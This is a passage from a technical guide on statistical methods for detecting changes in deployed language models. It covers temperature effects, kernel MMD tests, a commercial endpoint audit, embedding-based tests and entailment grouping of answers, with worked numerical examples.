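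A tied prompt for one model is of little use for another. When different providers served the same model, the odds that a prompt was tied on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was tied on the other. Between different models, the odds were only 1.07 times as high, which is almost no relationship. Even for the same model, the provider can make a large difference. An earlier search of 93 endpoints found tied prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none in about 15,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock.

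Of those 93 endpoints, 53 had at least one tied prompt, and the researchers monitored them daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case: on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other providers, may reflect a similar replacement that Together AI had announced on January 23. Because seven of the eight changes are unconfirmed, they don't establish how often the method is right. The four-day rule also excluded brief faults and any change in the first or last days of the period.

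### What temperature zero hides

A test on tied prompts works well for detecting any change in a model, however small. It can't measure how much the change matters to users, because temperature zero can hide or exaggerate differences in deployed behaviour.

Suppose an update lowers the rate at which a model refuses a dangerous request at T = 1 from 99% to 95%, so users at that temperature receive five times as many harmful answers. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, the share of harmful answers at T = 0.5 rises only from 0.01% to 0.28%. At T = 0 both versions always refuse, however many answers the examiner collects.

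The opposite error occurs near a tie. If an update changes the gap between yes and no from 0.02 to −0.02, the share of yes answers at T = 1 falls from 50.5% to 49.5%. At T = 0, without serving noise, it falls from 100% to 0%. An examiner who reported the T = 0 result as a reversal of the model's values would greatly overstate the change that users see at T = 1.

A claim about deployed behaviour therefore requires sampling at the deployment temperature, with the same truncation that users get, even when another temperature would give more power. In the patient example, a fall from 84% to 76% yes at T = 1 becomes a fall from 96.5% to 90.9% at T = 0.5. A test at T = 0.5 would need about a quarter fewer answers to detect the change, but it would estimate a difference of 5.6 percentage points instead of the 8 that users see at T = 1.

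### When the setting does not work as expected

An endpoint may apply a different temperature from the one the examiner requests, which can affect the output in much the same way as a change of model. Gao and colleagues compared each of three models at T = 1 with the same model at 0.5 and at 1.5. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the kernel test detected a difference in 97% to 100% of trials. Zhu and colleagues changed the temperature and top-p of two models from their defaults and found that the rank-based test detected the mismatches more reliably than the kernel test.

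In Gao and colleagues' audit of commercial endpoints, Perplexity's versions of the Llama models failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B also seemed to give less varied answers than the original, although the requests explicitly set T = 1. A lower temperature on the server would have that effect, but other changes to the model could too.

Temperature zero needs particular care. It doesn't guarantee identical answers, as the 80 versions of the Feynman answer showed. Chauvin and colleagues also noticed that many endpoints behaved differently at T = 0 than their results at very small positive temperatures would suggest, and they suspect special rules in the serving software. Anthropic had such a rule from December 2024 to August 2025, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. It was a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a token when the temperature was zero. An examiner who compared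 answers at T = 0 from before and after such a change might mistake the change for a new model. Repeating the test at a small positive temperature, such as 0.01, would help to distinguish a changed rule from a changed model.

Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and OpenRouter says the same of Claude Opus 4.7. A request for T = 0 runs at whatever temperature the provider has chosen. To check for this, an examiner can choose a prompt with widely varying answers and send it several dozen times at T = 0, then again with no temperature specified. If the answers vary just as much both times, the endpoint is probably ignoring the setting. B3IT loses most of its advantage on such a model, because the signal from a tie depends on a low temperature. Tests of deployed behaviour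 still work, since the examiner's requests run at the same temperature as everyone else's.

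## Testing for any difference in the text with kernels

The examiner now needs a number that measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. In the patient example, it was the difference between the two counts of "yes". Most answers are dozens or hundreds of words long, so it is less obvious what to count.

### Counting identical answers

The simplest approach treats every complete answer as a category of its own and counts how often each model produced it. Statisticians call the resulting counts multinomial. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, compare two sets of counts with the statistic

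Z = Σᵢ [(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the numbers of times answer i appears in the reference and candidate samples. The sum covers every answer that appears at least once. Z averages about zero when the two distributions are equal, and large values are evidence of a difference. With 42 and 30 yeses and 8 and 20 noes, Z is 1 + 4.14 = 5.14.

An answer that appears only once adds (1 − 1)/1 = 0. One that appears twice adds 1 if both copies came from the same model and −1 if each model produced one. Only repeated answers can therefore affect Z, and long answers almost never repeat. Suppose two answers that have matched so far have an 80% chance of sharing the next token. The chance that they match for 50 tokens is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Ten answers from each model to each of 25 prompts make 4,750 pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the examiner should expect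 about 0.07 identical pairs. If there are none, Z is zero for the real labels and for every shuffle, and the p-value is 1 however different the models are.

Better statistics can't remove this problem entirely. Chan and colleagues measure distance by the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, called the ℓ₁ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. They ask how many samples a test needs to distinguish equal distributions over n possible answers from distributions at least ε apart, and be right at least two thirds of the time. The number grows in proportion to

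max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), n^(1/2)/ε²),

and Chan and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million possible answers and ε = 0.5, the first term is about 25,000 and the second is 4,000. The second becomes the larger one when ε falls below n^(−1/4), which is 0.03 here. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so these figures show how the cost grows and aren't sample sizes to plan with. Estimating both distributions in full and then comparing them would be far more expensive, with a cost proportional to n/ε², or 4 million.

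In the hard cases that Canonne (2020) describes in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, both models give a set of common answers with the same probabilities and differ only in a much larger set of rare answers. Nearly all the repeated answers are common ones, which don't help tell the models apart. According to *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010), a test with far fewer than n^(2/3) samples can't detect some differences as large as an ℓ₁ distance of 1, where half of one model's probability would have to move to match the other's.

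Under the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the error probability from 1/3 to 1/1,000 less than doubles the n^(2/3) term in the number of samples required. A test that must also accept nearly equal distributions needs many more samples. Canonne reports that it needs about n/log n, which is almost proportional to n.

In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, the number of possible strings, n, is about 5 × 10²⁵⁶, though nearly all of them have almost no probability. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, discard improbable strings before testing samples against a known reference, but the number of samples they need still grows almost in proportion to the number of strings they keep. A practical test for long answers has to count similar strings as partial matches.

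### From exact matches to similarity

A *kernel* is a function k(y, y′) that scores how similar two texts are. The score must equal the result of turning each text into a list of numbers, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The *feature map*, written φ, is the rule that turns a text into its list. A model's mean features are the average of these lists over all the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

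The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between the mean features of two models. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square depends only on average similarities:

MMD²(P, Q) = ‖E φ(y) − E φ(z)‖² = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z),

where y and y′ are independent answers from the reference model P, z and z′ are independent answers from the candidate Q, and E denotes an average over those draws. The formula adds the average similarity within each model and subtracts twice the average similarity between the models. If the models have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

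With m answers from the reference and n from the candidate, the unbiased estimate is

[1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, zⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each answer with itself, because including it would make a model's answers look more alike than they are. The estimate averages zero when the models are the same, so it can be negative.

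Published MMD formulas differ in small ways. Gao and colleagues use "MMD" to mean the squared MMD. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) calls its estimate unbiased but includes the self-comparisons. Including them inflates the estimated distance, but with equal sample sizes it doesn't change the p-value of a permutation test, because the estimates with and without them rank the shuffles in the same order.

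Exact matching is the special case where k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each answer. For rates of yes of 84% and 60%, that is 2 × 0.24² = 0.115, and the unbiased estimate from the fifty answers per model is 0.100. Shuffling the labels gives the same p-value as before, 0.0135, because with yes-or-no answers and equal samples the statistic increases with the gap in yeses. This kernel is nearly useless when probability is spread over many answers. Two models that each choose evenly among a million answers, with no answer in common, have an MMD² of only 0.000002.

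### Three kernels for text

Gao and colleagues compared the exact-match kernel with two that also count partial matches. The Hamming kernel pads the shorter of two answers, then counts the positions at which they have the same token. The all-substrings kernel multiplies the number of times each run of tokens occurs in one answer by the number of times it occurs in the other, then adds up the products.

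If each word is one token, "tell the patient" and "always tell the patient" have an exact-match score of 0. Their Hamming score is also 0 because the extra word shifts the others out of position, as Hugging Face's missing space did. Their all-substrings score is 6 because they share three single words, two pairs of words and the whole phrase "tell the patient". The all-substrings kernel is much slower to compute, and the researchers used 100 simulations to find its p-values, compared with 1,000 for the other kernels.

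With a *universal* kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The exact-match and all-substrings kernels are universal, but the Hamming kernel is not. Its mean features are the probabilities of each token at each position, so its MMD² adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and ignores which tokens occur together.

Suppose a prompt describes two patients and asks, for each in turn, whether the doctor should tell the truth. The reference model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" half the time. The candidate answers "yes no" half the time and "no yes" half the time. Only the reference gives the same answer for both patients, but both models say yes to each question half the time. The Hamming MMD² is therefore zero, and a test based on it can't detect the difference with any number of samples. The exact-match MMD² is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and a few dozen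 answers would be more than enough to detect it.

With long answers and few samples, the Hamming kernel usually does better than exact matching. Nearly every pair of answers scores zero under exact matching, whereas the Hamming kernel compares a pair of 50-token answers at 50 positions. A change that slightly alters the probabilities at many positions adds a little to the Hamming statistic at each of them. Universality guarantees only that a test will detect any given difference as the number of samples grows without limit.

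Gretton and colleagues prove that no test can guarantee more than this without assumptions about the difference. In a language-model version of their example, the candidate only stores 2,500 answers drawn from the reference model and returns one at random each time. Fifty answers from this candidate repeat no stored entry about 61% of the time, and are then indistinguishable from fifty fresh answers from the reference. (The paper puts this figure above 63%, which is slightly too high for samples of ten or more.) A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect such candidates at most about 42% of the time on average, whatever kernel it uses.

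### A worked example with eight answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a three-word answer on what a doctor should do about a dying patient's diagnosis. The examiner has four answers from each model. Each cell of the table is the number of positions where two answers have the same word.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Tell her today | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
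| R2: Tell her gently | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R3: Tell them today | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R4: Tell her everything | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1: Ask her first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C2: Ask them first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| C3: Ask her family | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
| C4: Ask her gently | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |

The six pairs of reference answers have a total similarity of 10, an average of 1.667. The six pairs of candidate answers also average 1.667. The 16 pairs with one answer from each model total 11, an average of 0.6875. The estimate of MMD² is therefore

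1.667 + 1.667 − 2 × 0.6875 = 1.958.

There are 70 ways to split eight answers into two labelled groups of four. Moving an answer to the other group only moves its row and column of the table, so the program doesn't need to compare any texts again. The real split has the highest score. The next highest is 0.792, the lowest is −0.958, and the average over all 70 is exactly zero.

Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the statistic, so splits come in pairs with the same score. Two of the 70 splits therefore reach 1.958, and the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, the smallest possible with four answers per model. A threshold of 0.01 would require at least five answers from each model, for which the minimum p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The exact-match kernel can't detect a difference on these data because all eight answers are different, so every split scores zero and the p-value is 1.

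The result depends mostly on the first word, which is always "Tell" for the reference model and "Ask" for the candidate. This could be a value-relevant shift if the candidate advises consulting people where the reference advises informing them. But the table, statistic and p-value would be the same if the candidate had written "Inform" instead of "Ask", even though "Inform her gently" and "Tell her gently" are the same advice.

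### Shuffling with several prompts

With more than one prompt, the kernel should compare only answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues therefore set the similarity to zero whenever the prompts differ, so the statistic adds up the differences found on each prompt.

They draw prompts at random and then shuffle all the prompt-answer pairs together, which is valid for that design. When the examiner has collected a fixed number of answers to each prompt, the answers should be shuffled only within each prompt. Otherwise, a prompt with ten answers from each model will often end up with eight in one group and twelve in the other. Because the kernel scores only pairs that share a prompt, these imbalances tend to raise the statistic in the shuffled data. The real data, which are balanced, then look less unusual than they should, and the test loses power.

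Adding prompts quickly lowers the smallest possible p-value. With two prompts and four answers from each model per prompt, there are 70 × 70 = 4,900 possible shuffles. Swapping the two groups on one prompt leaves its MMD² unchanged, so at least four shuffles tie for the highest score, and the smallest possible p-value is 4/4,900, or about 0.0008.

The statistic squares the difference on each prompt before adding, so it doesn't show the direction of a shift in values. A candidate that says yes 8 percentage points less often on every prompt scores about the same as one that says yes 8 points less often on half the prompts and 8 points more often on the other half. A behaviour score averaged over the prompts, such as the rate of yes answers, would fall by 8 points for the first candidate and stay the same for the second.

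With ten answers per model, the answers to a single prompt can be split in 184,756 ways, so the program has to sample shuffles at random and use the corrected p-value, (b + 1)/(w + 1). The permutation procedure printed in Gao and colleagues' paper uses the uncorrected share b/w, and they ran it with 100 shuffles. An examiner who rejects whenever b/w is at most 0.01 would then reject when b is 0 or 1, which happens in about 2 of every 101 tests of identical models, about twice the intended rate.

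Computing time is rarely a problem with the few hundred answers of a typical API audit. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test*, point out that the time each shuffle takes grows with the square of the sample size. Their alternative avoids shuffling by splitting the sample and rescaling the statistic, but it has slightly less power. It is mainly useful for much larger samples.

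### Detecting altered models

Gao and colleagues tested these kernels on models they had altered. The prompts were 25 Wikipedia passages of 100 characters each, in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian, and the answers had at most 50 tokens. The test used 250 answers from each model, an average of ten per prompt, with a threshold of 0.05. They repeated the experiment with ten different sets of prompts and estimated power from 100 simulations for each set.

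The reference was the full-precision model. Some altered versions were quantised, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others added a watermark, which makes the model favour certain tokens so that the provider can later recognise its text. For five Llama and Mistral models, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. The table gives its power for some of the models.

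| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test's power varies widely around the median. For Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the test detected 8-bit quantisation hardly more often than it raised false alarms. An examiner can't assume 77% power for a new model, and should measure the power by altering a copy of the reference model where the weights are available.

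The exact-match kernel did much worse on the same kind of prompt. On a mixed-language set, it detected the three alterations only 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 79% to 100% for the Hamming test. It did better on a set of coding problems, presumably because solutions to the same problem are more often identical. There it detected 4-bit quantisation 77% of the time, while the Hamming test detected it 100% of the time.

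A kernel can give partial credit for similar texts and still have low power. The researchers also tried a kernel based on the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It should handle an extra word at the start better than the Hamming kernel does, but its power on Llama 3 8B was only 14% to 16%. A likely reason is that its formula, exp(−distance), gives two answers 40 edits apart a similarity of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which makes it almost the same as exact matching for long answers.

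The Hamming test's main weakness was in detecting half precision. Its power rose only slowly as the number of answers per prompt went from ten to 100, while other tests in the comparison reached full power with enough samples. The researchers concluded that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 weight updates, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages. This suggests that if developers use a test for any change to check that an update left other subjects unaffected, it will flag almost every update, including harmless ones.

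### Telling whole models apart

Different models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers compared them character by character. This makes differences harder to detect, because an answer of 50 tokens can be 1,000 characters long. With ten answers per prompt, power to detect 8-bit quantisation of Llama 3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, but it rose to 96% with 50 answers per prompt.

Swapping one model for another was still easy to detect. Among 13 models, including five from OpenAI, the test had 100% power for every pair tried outside the Llama family. Within that family, power varied and depended on which model was the reference. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the test detected a switch to Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time, compared with 53% when the roles were reversed.

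MMD² also estimates how far apart the models are. By this measure, models from the same family were usually closer to each other than to similarly sized models from other families, which the researchers attribute to shared training data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were an exception, as they were not close.

### The audit of commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the character-level Hamming test to 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models. They tested all four models on Wikipedia passages, and also tested the two smaller ones on coding problems and chat questions with answers of up to 250 tokens. They used a threshold of 0.01, divided by three when they combined the three sets of prompts. An endpoint failed if the test rejected it in at least half of repeated samples. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 per endpoint.

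The eleven endpoints that failed were all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks AI. Most failed in nearly every repetition, but a few results were close to the 50% threshold. Amazon's Llama 3 70B had a rejection rate of 32% on the Wikipedia prompts and 58% in the combined results. Replicate's version of the same model passed with a rate of 48%, although the procedure never rejected a genuine full-precision copy more than 6% of the time. The threshold is therefore lenient, and the count of eleven may be too low.

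The results depended heavily on the prompts. The test rejected Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B in 4% of samples on Wikipedia passages and 100% on coding problems, so an examiner who used only the Wikipedia passages would probably have found no difference.

A pass was weak evidence for some models. The researchers ran the whole audit procedure on their own altered copies, and it caught 4-bit quantisation every time. But it never caught an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, and caught one of Llama 3.1 8B only 12% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, and all four of its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

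Some deviations were as large as the difference between two different models. The distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's original was 0.03, about the same as between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Whether the difference matters

A rejection is evidence only that the two models produce different text on the chosen prompts, and the difference may be as trivial as a missing space.

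Gao and colleagues used the coding problems to check how closely MMD² tracks quality, since a program can test whether each solution works. They compared MMD² with the absolute difference in the share of problems solved, across pairs of endpoints and model versions. A linear fit on MMD² explained about 39% of the variation in those differences (R² = 0.392). They see this as a reason to inspect answers by hand when the estimated distance is large, particularly on tasks that a program can't grade.

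In some of the pairs where MMD² tracked the difference in accuracy least closely, both versions did badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, Perplexity's endpoint solved 6% of the problems and the 4-bit version solved none, so their accuracy was almost the same. But Perplexity's endpoint wrote incorrect code while the 4-bit version wrote nonsense, and MMD² was high. A large distance doesn't imply a decline in accuracy either, since some deviating endpoints solved more problems than the original did. Versions that the audit accepted could also differ in accuracy. It accepted both full and half precision as legitimate references, but Llama 3.1 8B solved 67% of the problems at full precision and 39% at half precision.

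None of these problems involved values, and the link could be even weaker for problems that do. A change in a model's moral advice may affect only one word in a long answer, and a change in rare answers barely changes MMD².

The examiner can find out what differs by using what Gretton and colleagues call the witness function. For any text, its value is proportional to the text's average similarity to the reference answers minus its average similarity to the candidate answers. Sorting all the answers by this value puts those most typical of the reference at one end and those most typical of the candidate at the other. In the eight-answer example, "Tell her today" would be near the reference end and "Ask them first" near the candidate end, and a person reading both ends could judge whether telling and asking amount to different advice. The sorted list helps the examiner read the answers but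 is not a second test, because some answers will be at the extremes even when the models are identical.

### Learned kernels and classifiers

The kernels so far are fixed in advance, but an examiner can instead choose one that separates the two models well, for example by training a neural network to produce the features. If the examiner tries many kernels on the same answers used for the final test and keeps the one with the largest MMD², that value will be high even for identical models. The usual remedy is to choose the kernel with part of the data and test with the rest, which leaves fewer answers for the test. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) cites MMD-FUSE, which learns and combines kernels without splitting the data. A permutation test can also account for the kernel choice if it repeats the whole selection after every shuffle.

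A classifier is a more direct approach, and *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) lists it among the alternatives to a fixed kernel. The examiner trains the classifier on half of the answers to predict which model wrote each one, then tests it on the other half. If the models have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 100 held-out answers, half from each model, it would get 59 or more right by luck only about 4% of the time.

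The classifier can learn combinations of words that the Hamming kernel leaves out, such as the difference between "yes yes" and "yes no". However, a score near 50% may only mean that the training set was too small or the classifier too simple. The classifier can also succeed by learning a trivial difference. If one model's answers always start with a space and the other's never do, it can be right every time without learning anything about the advice that follows.

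## Comparing meaning instead of wording

Most differences in wording don't change the advice a model gives. Suppose the reference model's answer about the dying patient is "The doctor should now tell her the truth". The answer "Honesty is the right course here" gives the same advice but has no word in the same position. The answer "The doctor should not tell her the truth" gives the opposite advice but differs from the original by only one letter.

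The Hamming kernel counts no matching words in the pair that agrees and seven out of eight in the pair that disagrees. The all-substrings kernel gives the pairs scores of 1 and 16, respectively. A test built on either kernel would be far more sensitive to a harmless change of phrasing than to a reversal of the advice. Three other procedures are designed to compare what the answers mean.

### Similarity between embeddings

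An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Rauba and colleagues build a test on these similarities:

1. Collect k answers from each model and embed all of them.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of reference answers. These k(k−1)/2 numbers form the distribution P₀, which describes how much the reference model's answers vary among themselves.
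3. Compute the similarity of every reference answer to every candidate answer. These k² numbers form P₁.
4. Measure the gap T between P₀ and P₁, and obtain its p-value with a permutation test on the answers.

For the gap they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

T = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M), with M = ½(P₀ + P₁),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions' probabilities. T is zero when P₀ and P₁ are equal and has a fixed maximum, so it also serves as an effect size. With few answers, though, T is well above zero even when nothing has changed, because two finite collections of similarities never match exactly. An effect size of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without the shuffled values beside it.

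Most of Rauba and colleagues' experiments changed the prompt instead of the model. They asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected that four medical roles would not change the answers and that four other roles, such as a comedian and a child, would. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 combined, none of the eight comparisons with medical roles was significant, and five of the eight with other roles were. The effect sizes for the medical roles still ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. For Gemma 2 9B, three of the four comparisons with medical roles were significant, and none of those with other roles were. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust. But nobody checked by hand whether the advice had changed, so a flaw in the test could also explain the result.

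They then kept the prompt fixed and compared several models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly, which is weak evidence that the others match GPT-4.

The results depend heavily on which measure of difference and which embedding model the test uses. In one set of experiments, the Jensen–Shannon divergence flagged two of the eight roles, while three versions of the energy distance flagged all eight. The test flagged three roles with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings and all eight with each of three other embedding models. The child role had the largest effect under all four embedding models, so the top of the ranking was more stable than the set of flagged roles. An examiner should choose both the measure and the embedding model before looking at the data.

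### Two blind spots

The statistic T leaves out the similarities among the candidate's own answers, and this can hide a large change. Suppose the similarity is 1 when two answers give the same verdict and 0 otherwise. If the reference model says yes with probability p and the candidate with probability q, the share of matching pairs differs between P₀ and P₁ by

[p² + (1−p)²] − [pq + (1−p)(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

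If p is 0.5, this is zero for every q. An evenly split reference model matches half of the candidate's answers whatever those answers are, so the test can't detect a candidate that always answers yes. With the roles reversed, it detects the difference easily. MMD² also includes the similarities among the candidate's answers and equals 0.5 in both directions, so it is a safer statistic to compute from embeddings.

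With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD² misses changes that don't affect the average embedding. A Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart, avoids this because it is universal, so MMD² is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

A statistic computed from embeddings cannot recover a difference that the embeddings barely reflect. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) took 1,000 correct answers to factual questions and rewrote each one with only the key fact changed. A general-purpose embedding model gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. If opposite verdicts on the patient were that similar, a fall in yes verdicts from 84% to 60% would produce an MMD² of only 0.010, compared with 0.115 if their similarity were zero. The shuffled values would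 shrink too, so the smaller MMD² would not be a problem by itself. But differently phrased answers with the same verdict can easily be less than 0.91 similar, and this variation makes the change in verdicts hard to detect.

Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model that reads the question along with the answer and separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They substituted it for the usual comparison in methods that use disagreement between answers to predict errors, which improved results in 120 of 126 settings. They trained it on factual questions, where correct answers agree with each other. Moral advice has no set of correct answers to train on, so the gain may not carry over.

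### Grouping answers by what they imply

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Tell her today" entails "Tell her", but not the reverse. If two answers entail each other, they make the same claim, and the examiner can put them in one group. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pool the answers that both models gave to one prompt, remove the labels and put the answers in random order.
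2. Ask an entailment model about each pair of answers, once in each direction.
3. Put answers that entail each other into the same group.
4. Restore the labels, count each model's answers in each group and test whether the counts differ.

Suppose fifty answers from each model fall into three groups.

| Advice | Reference | Candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her the truth now | 32 | 18 | 50 |
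| Ask her how much she wants to know | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Speak to the family first | 6 | 14 | 20 |

If the models were the same, each would be expected to supply half of every group, or 25, 15 and 10 answers. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared departures from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

2 × 7²/25 + 2 × 3²/15 + 2 × 4²/10 = 3.92 + 1.20 + 3.20 = 8.32.

With three groups and two models, the chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 0.0156. Shuffling the labels gives an exact p-value of 0.0165, and this method remains reliable when some groups are too small for the approximation. The three terms of the chi-squared statistic, one per group, show that the models differ mostly in the first and last groups. With several prompts, the examiner groups the answers to each prompt separately, adds up the statistics from all prompts and shuffles labels only within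 each prompt.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) uses this kind of grouping to compare six models that answer questions about images. For each question, it pools ten answers from each model, groups them using a small Qwen model to judge entailment, and compares the share of each model's answers in each group with the average share for the other models. A model scores high when its answers agree with each other but differ from the other models' answers. The method flags scores above a fixed threshold without computing a p-value, so it has no stated false-alarm rate.

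In one experiment, they fine-tuned 15 model copies to speak negatively about a brand and, as a harmless update, another 15 on the same amount of neutral material. The method flagged 14 of the negative copies, 2 of the neutral ones and 1 of 15 unaltered models. By contrast, the kernel test on wording often detected light fine-tuning on computer code, even when the answers it compared had nothing to do with code.

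Grouping also works when the examiner doesn't know in advance which positions the models might take. Liao and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of questions about images of Asian people and 49.1% of those about images of Middle Eastern people, while four of the six models they tested refused at most 2.2% for any group.

### Wrong groups and missing groups

Entailment models make two kinds of mistake. The first is that they can separate answers that mean the same thing, especially when one is longer. Hoche and colleagues used entailment models to score 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, like "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and the average score was only 0.29. If the candidate's answers are shorter than the reference's, they may end up in groups of their own, and the test will then report a difference in meaning when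 the answers differ only in length. Liao and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore wording and level of detail, which should help.

The opposite mistake is to merge answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) reports a check of 200 pairs of short answers that a small entailment model had treated as equivalent. The one rater judged 16 pairs (8%) clearly wrong, including "kiwano" and "kiwi", and sampling error puts the rate at roughly 5% to 13%. Wrong merges hide differences between the models being compared. In the worked example, if the entailment model had combined "tell her now" with "ask her how much she wants to know", the counts would be 44 and 6 for one model and 36 and 14 for the other, and the permutation p-value would rise from 0.0165 to 0.078.

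People don't fully agree on the right groups either. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), two annotators rated the quality of 100 groups of claims on a five-point scale, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. But they agreed 87% of the time on whether a particular claim was missing from a group. A language model's quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the final human ratings, for which a third annotator broke ties.

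The algorithm in *Propaganda AI* (2025) groups answers by going down the list, starting a group with the first ungrouped answer and adding later answers that entail it and are entailed by it. Chejarla notes that groups formed by this greedy method can depend on the order of the answers when equivalence isn't transitive. If all the reference answers came first, they would start most of the groups. The groups would then depend partly on which model wrote each answer, and shuffling the labels afterwards would no longer give a valid test. The first step therefore puts the pooled answers in random order.

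Liao and colleagues group any two answers connected through a chain of equivalent pairs, so the groups don't depend on the order of the answers. But this can group answers that don't match each other. When they required every pair in a group to match, the number of flagged cases fell from 142 to 138, and nine of the ten highest-scoring cases stayed in the top ten.

Small samples also miss groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) considers a model whose groups have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With five groups, a sample of ten answers misses one on average. The rarest group has a probability of 8.8% and is absent from 40% of such samples. The rare group may be the important one for an examiner interested in values. Harmful advice that appears in 2% of answers is absent from 36% of samples of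 fifty answers.

Groups that contain only one answer can be a sign that the sample has missed other groups. By the Good–Turing rule, if f₁ of the n answers are alone in their group, the next answer has a probability of about f₁/n of belonging to a group not yet seen. If ten answers form groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, that probability is about 20%. McCabe and colleagues use this rule to estimate the total number of groups as kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number of groups observed. In this example, the estimate is five.

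*Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) estimates unseen categories with a more elaborate model of the counts. An examiner can use such estimates to decide whether to collect more answers, but not to learn what the missing answers would recommend. The estimates also ignore which group is which. So does semantic entropy, a popular measure of how evenly a model's answers are spread over groups. A model that answers yes 84% of the time has the same entropy as one that answers no 84% of the time, so comparing entropies would miss a complete reversal.

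### Scoring one behaviour

An examiner who knows which property matters can skip grouping the answers and give each one a behaviour score instead. The score can come from a classifier trained for this or from a judge model, which is a language model that labels answers according to written instructions. In the patient example, the instruction might be to record 1 if the answer recommends telling her the truth and 0 otherwise. The examiner can then apply the test on fifty answers to these labels.

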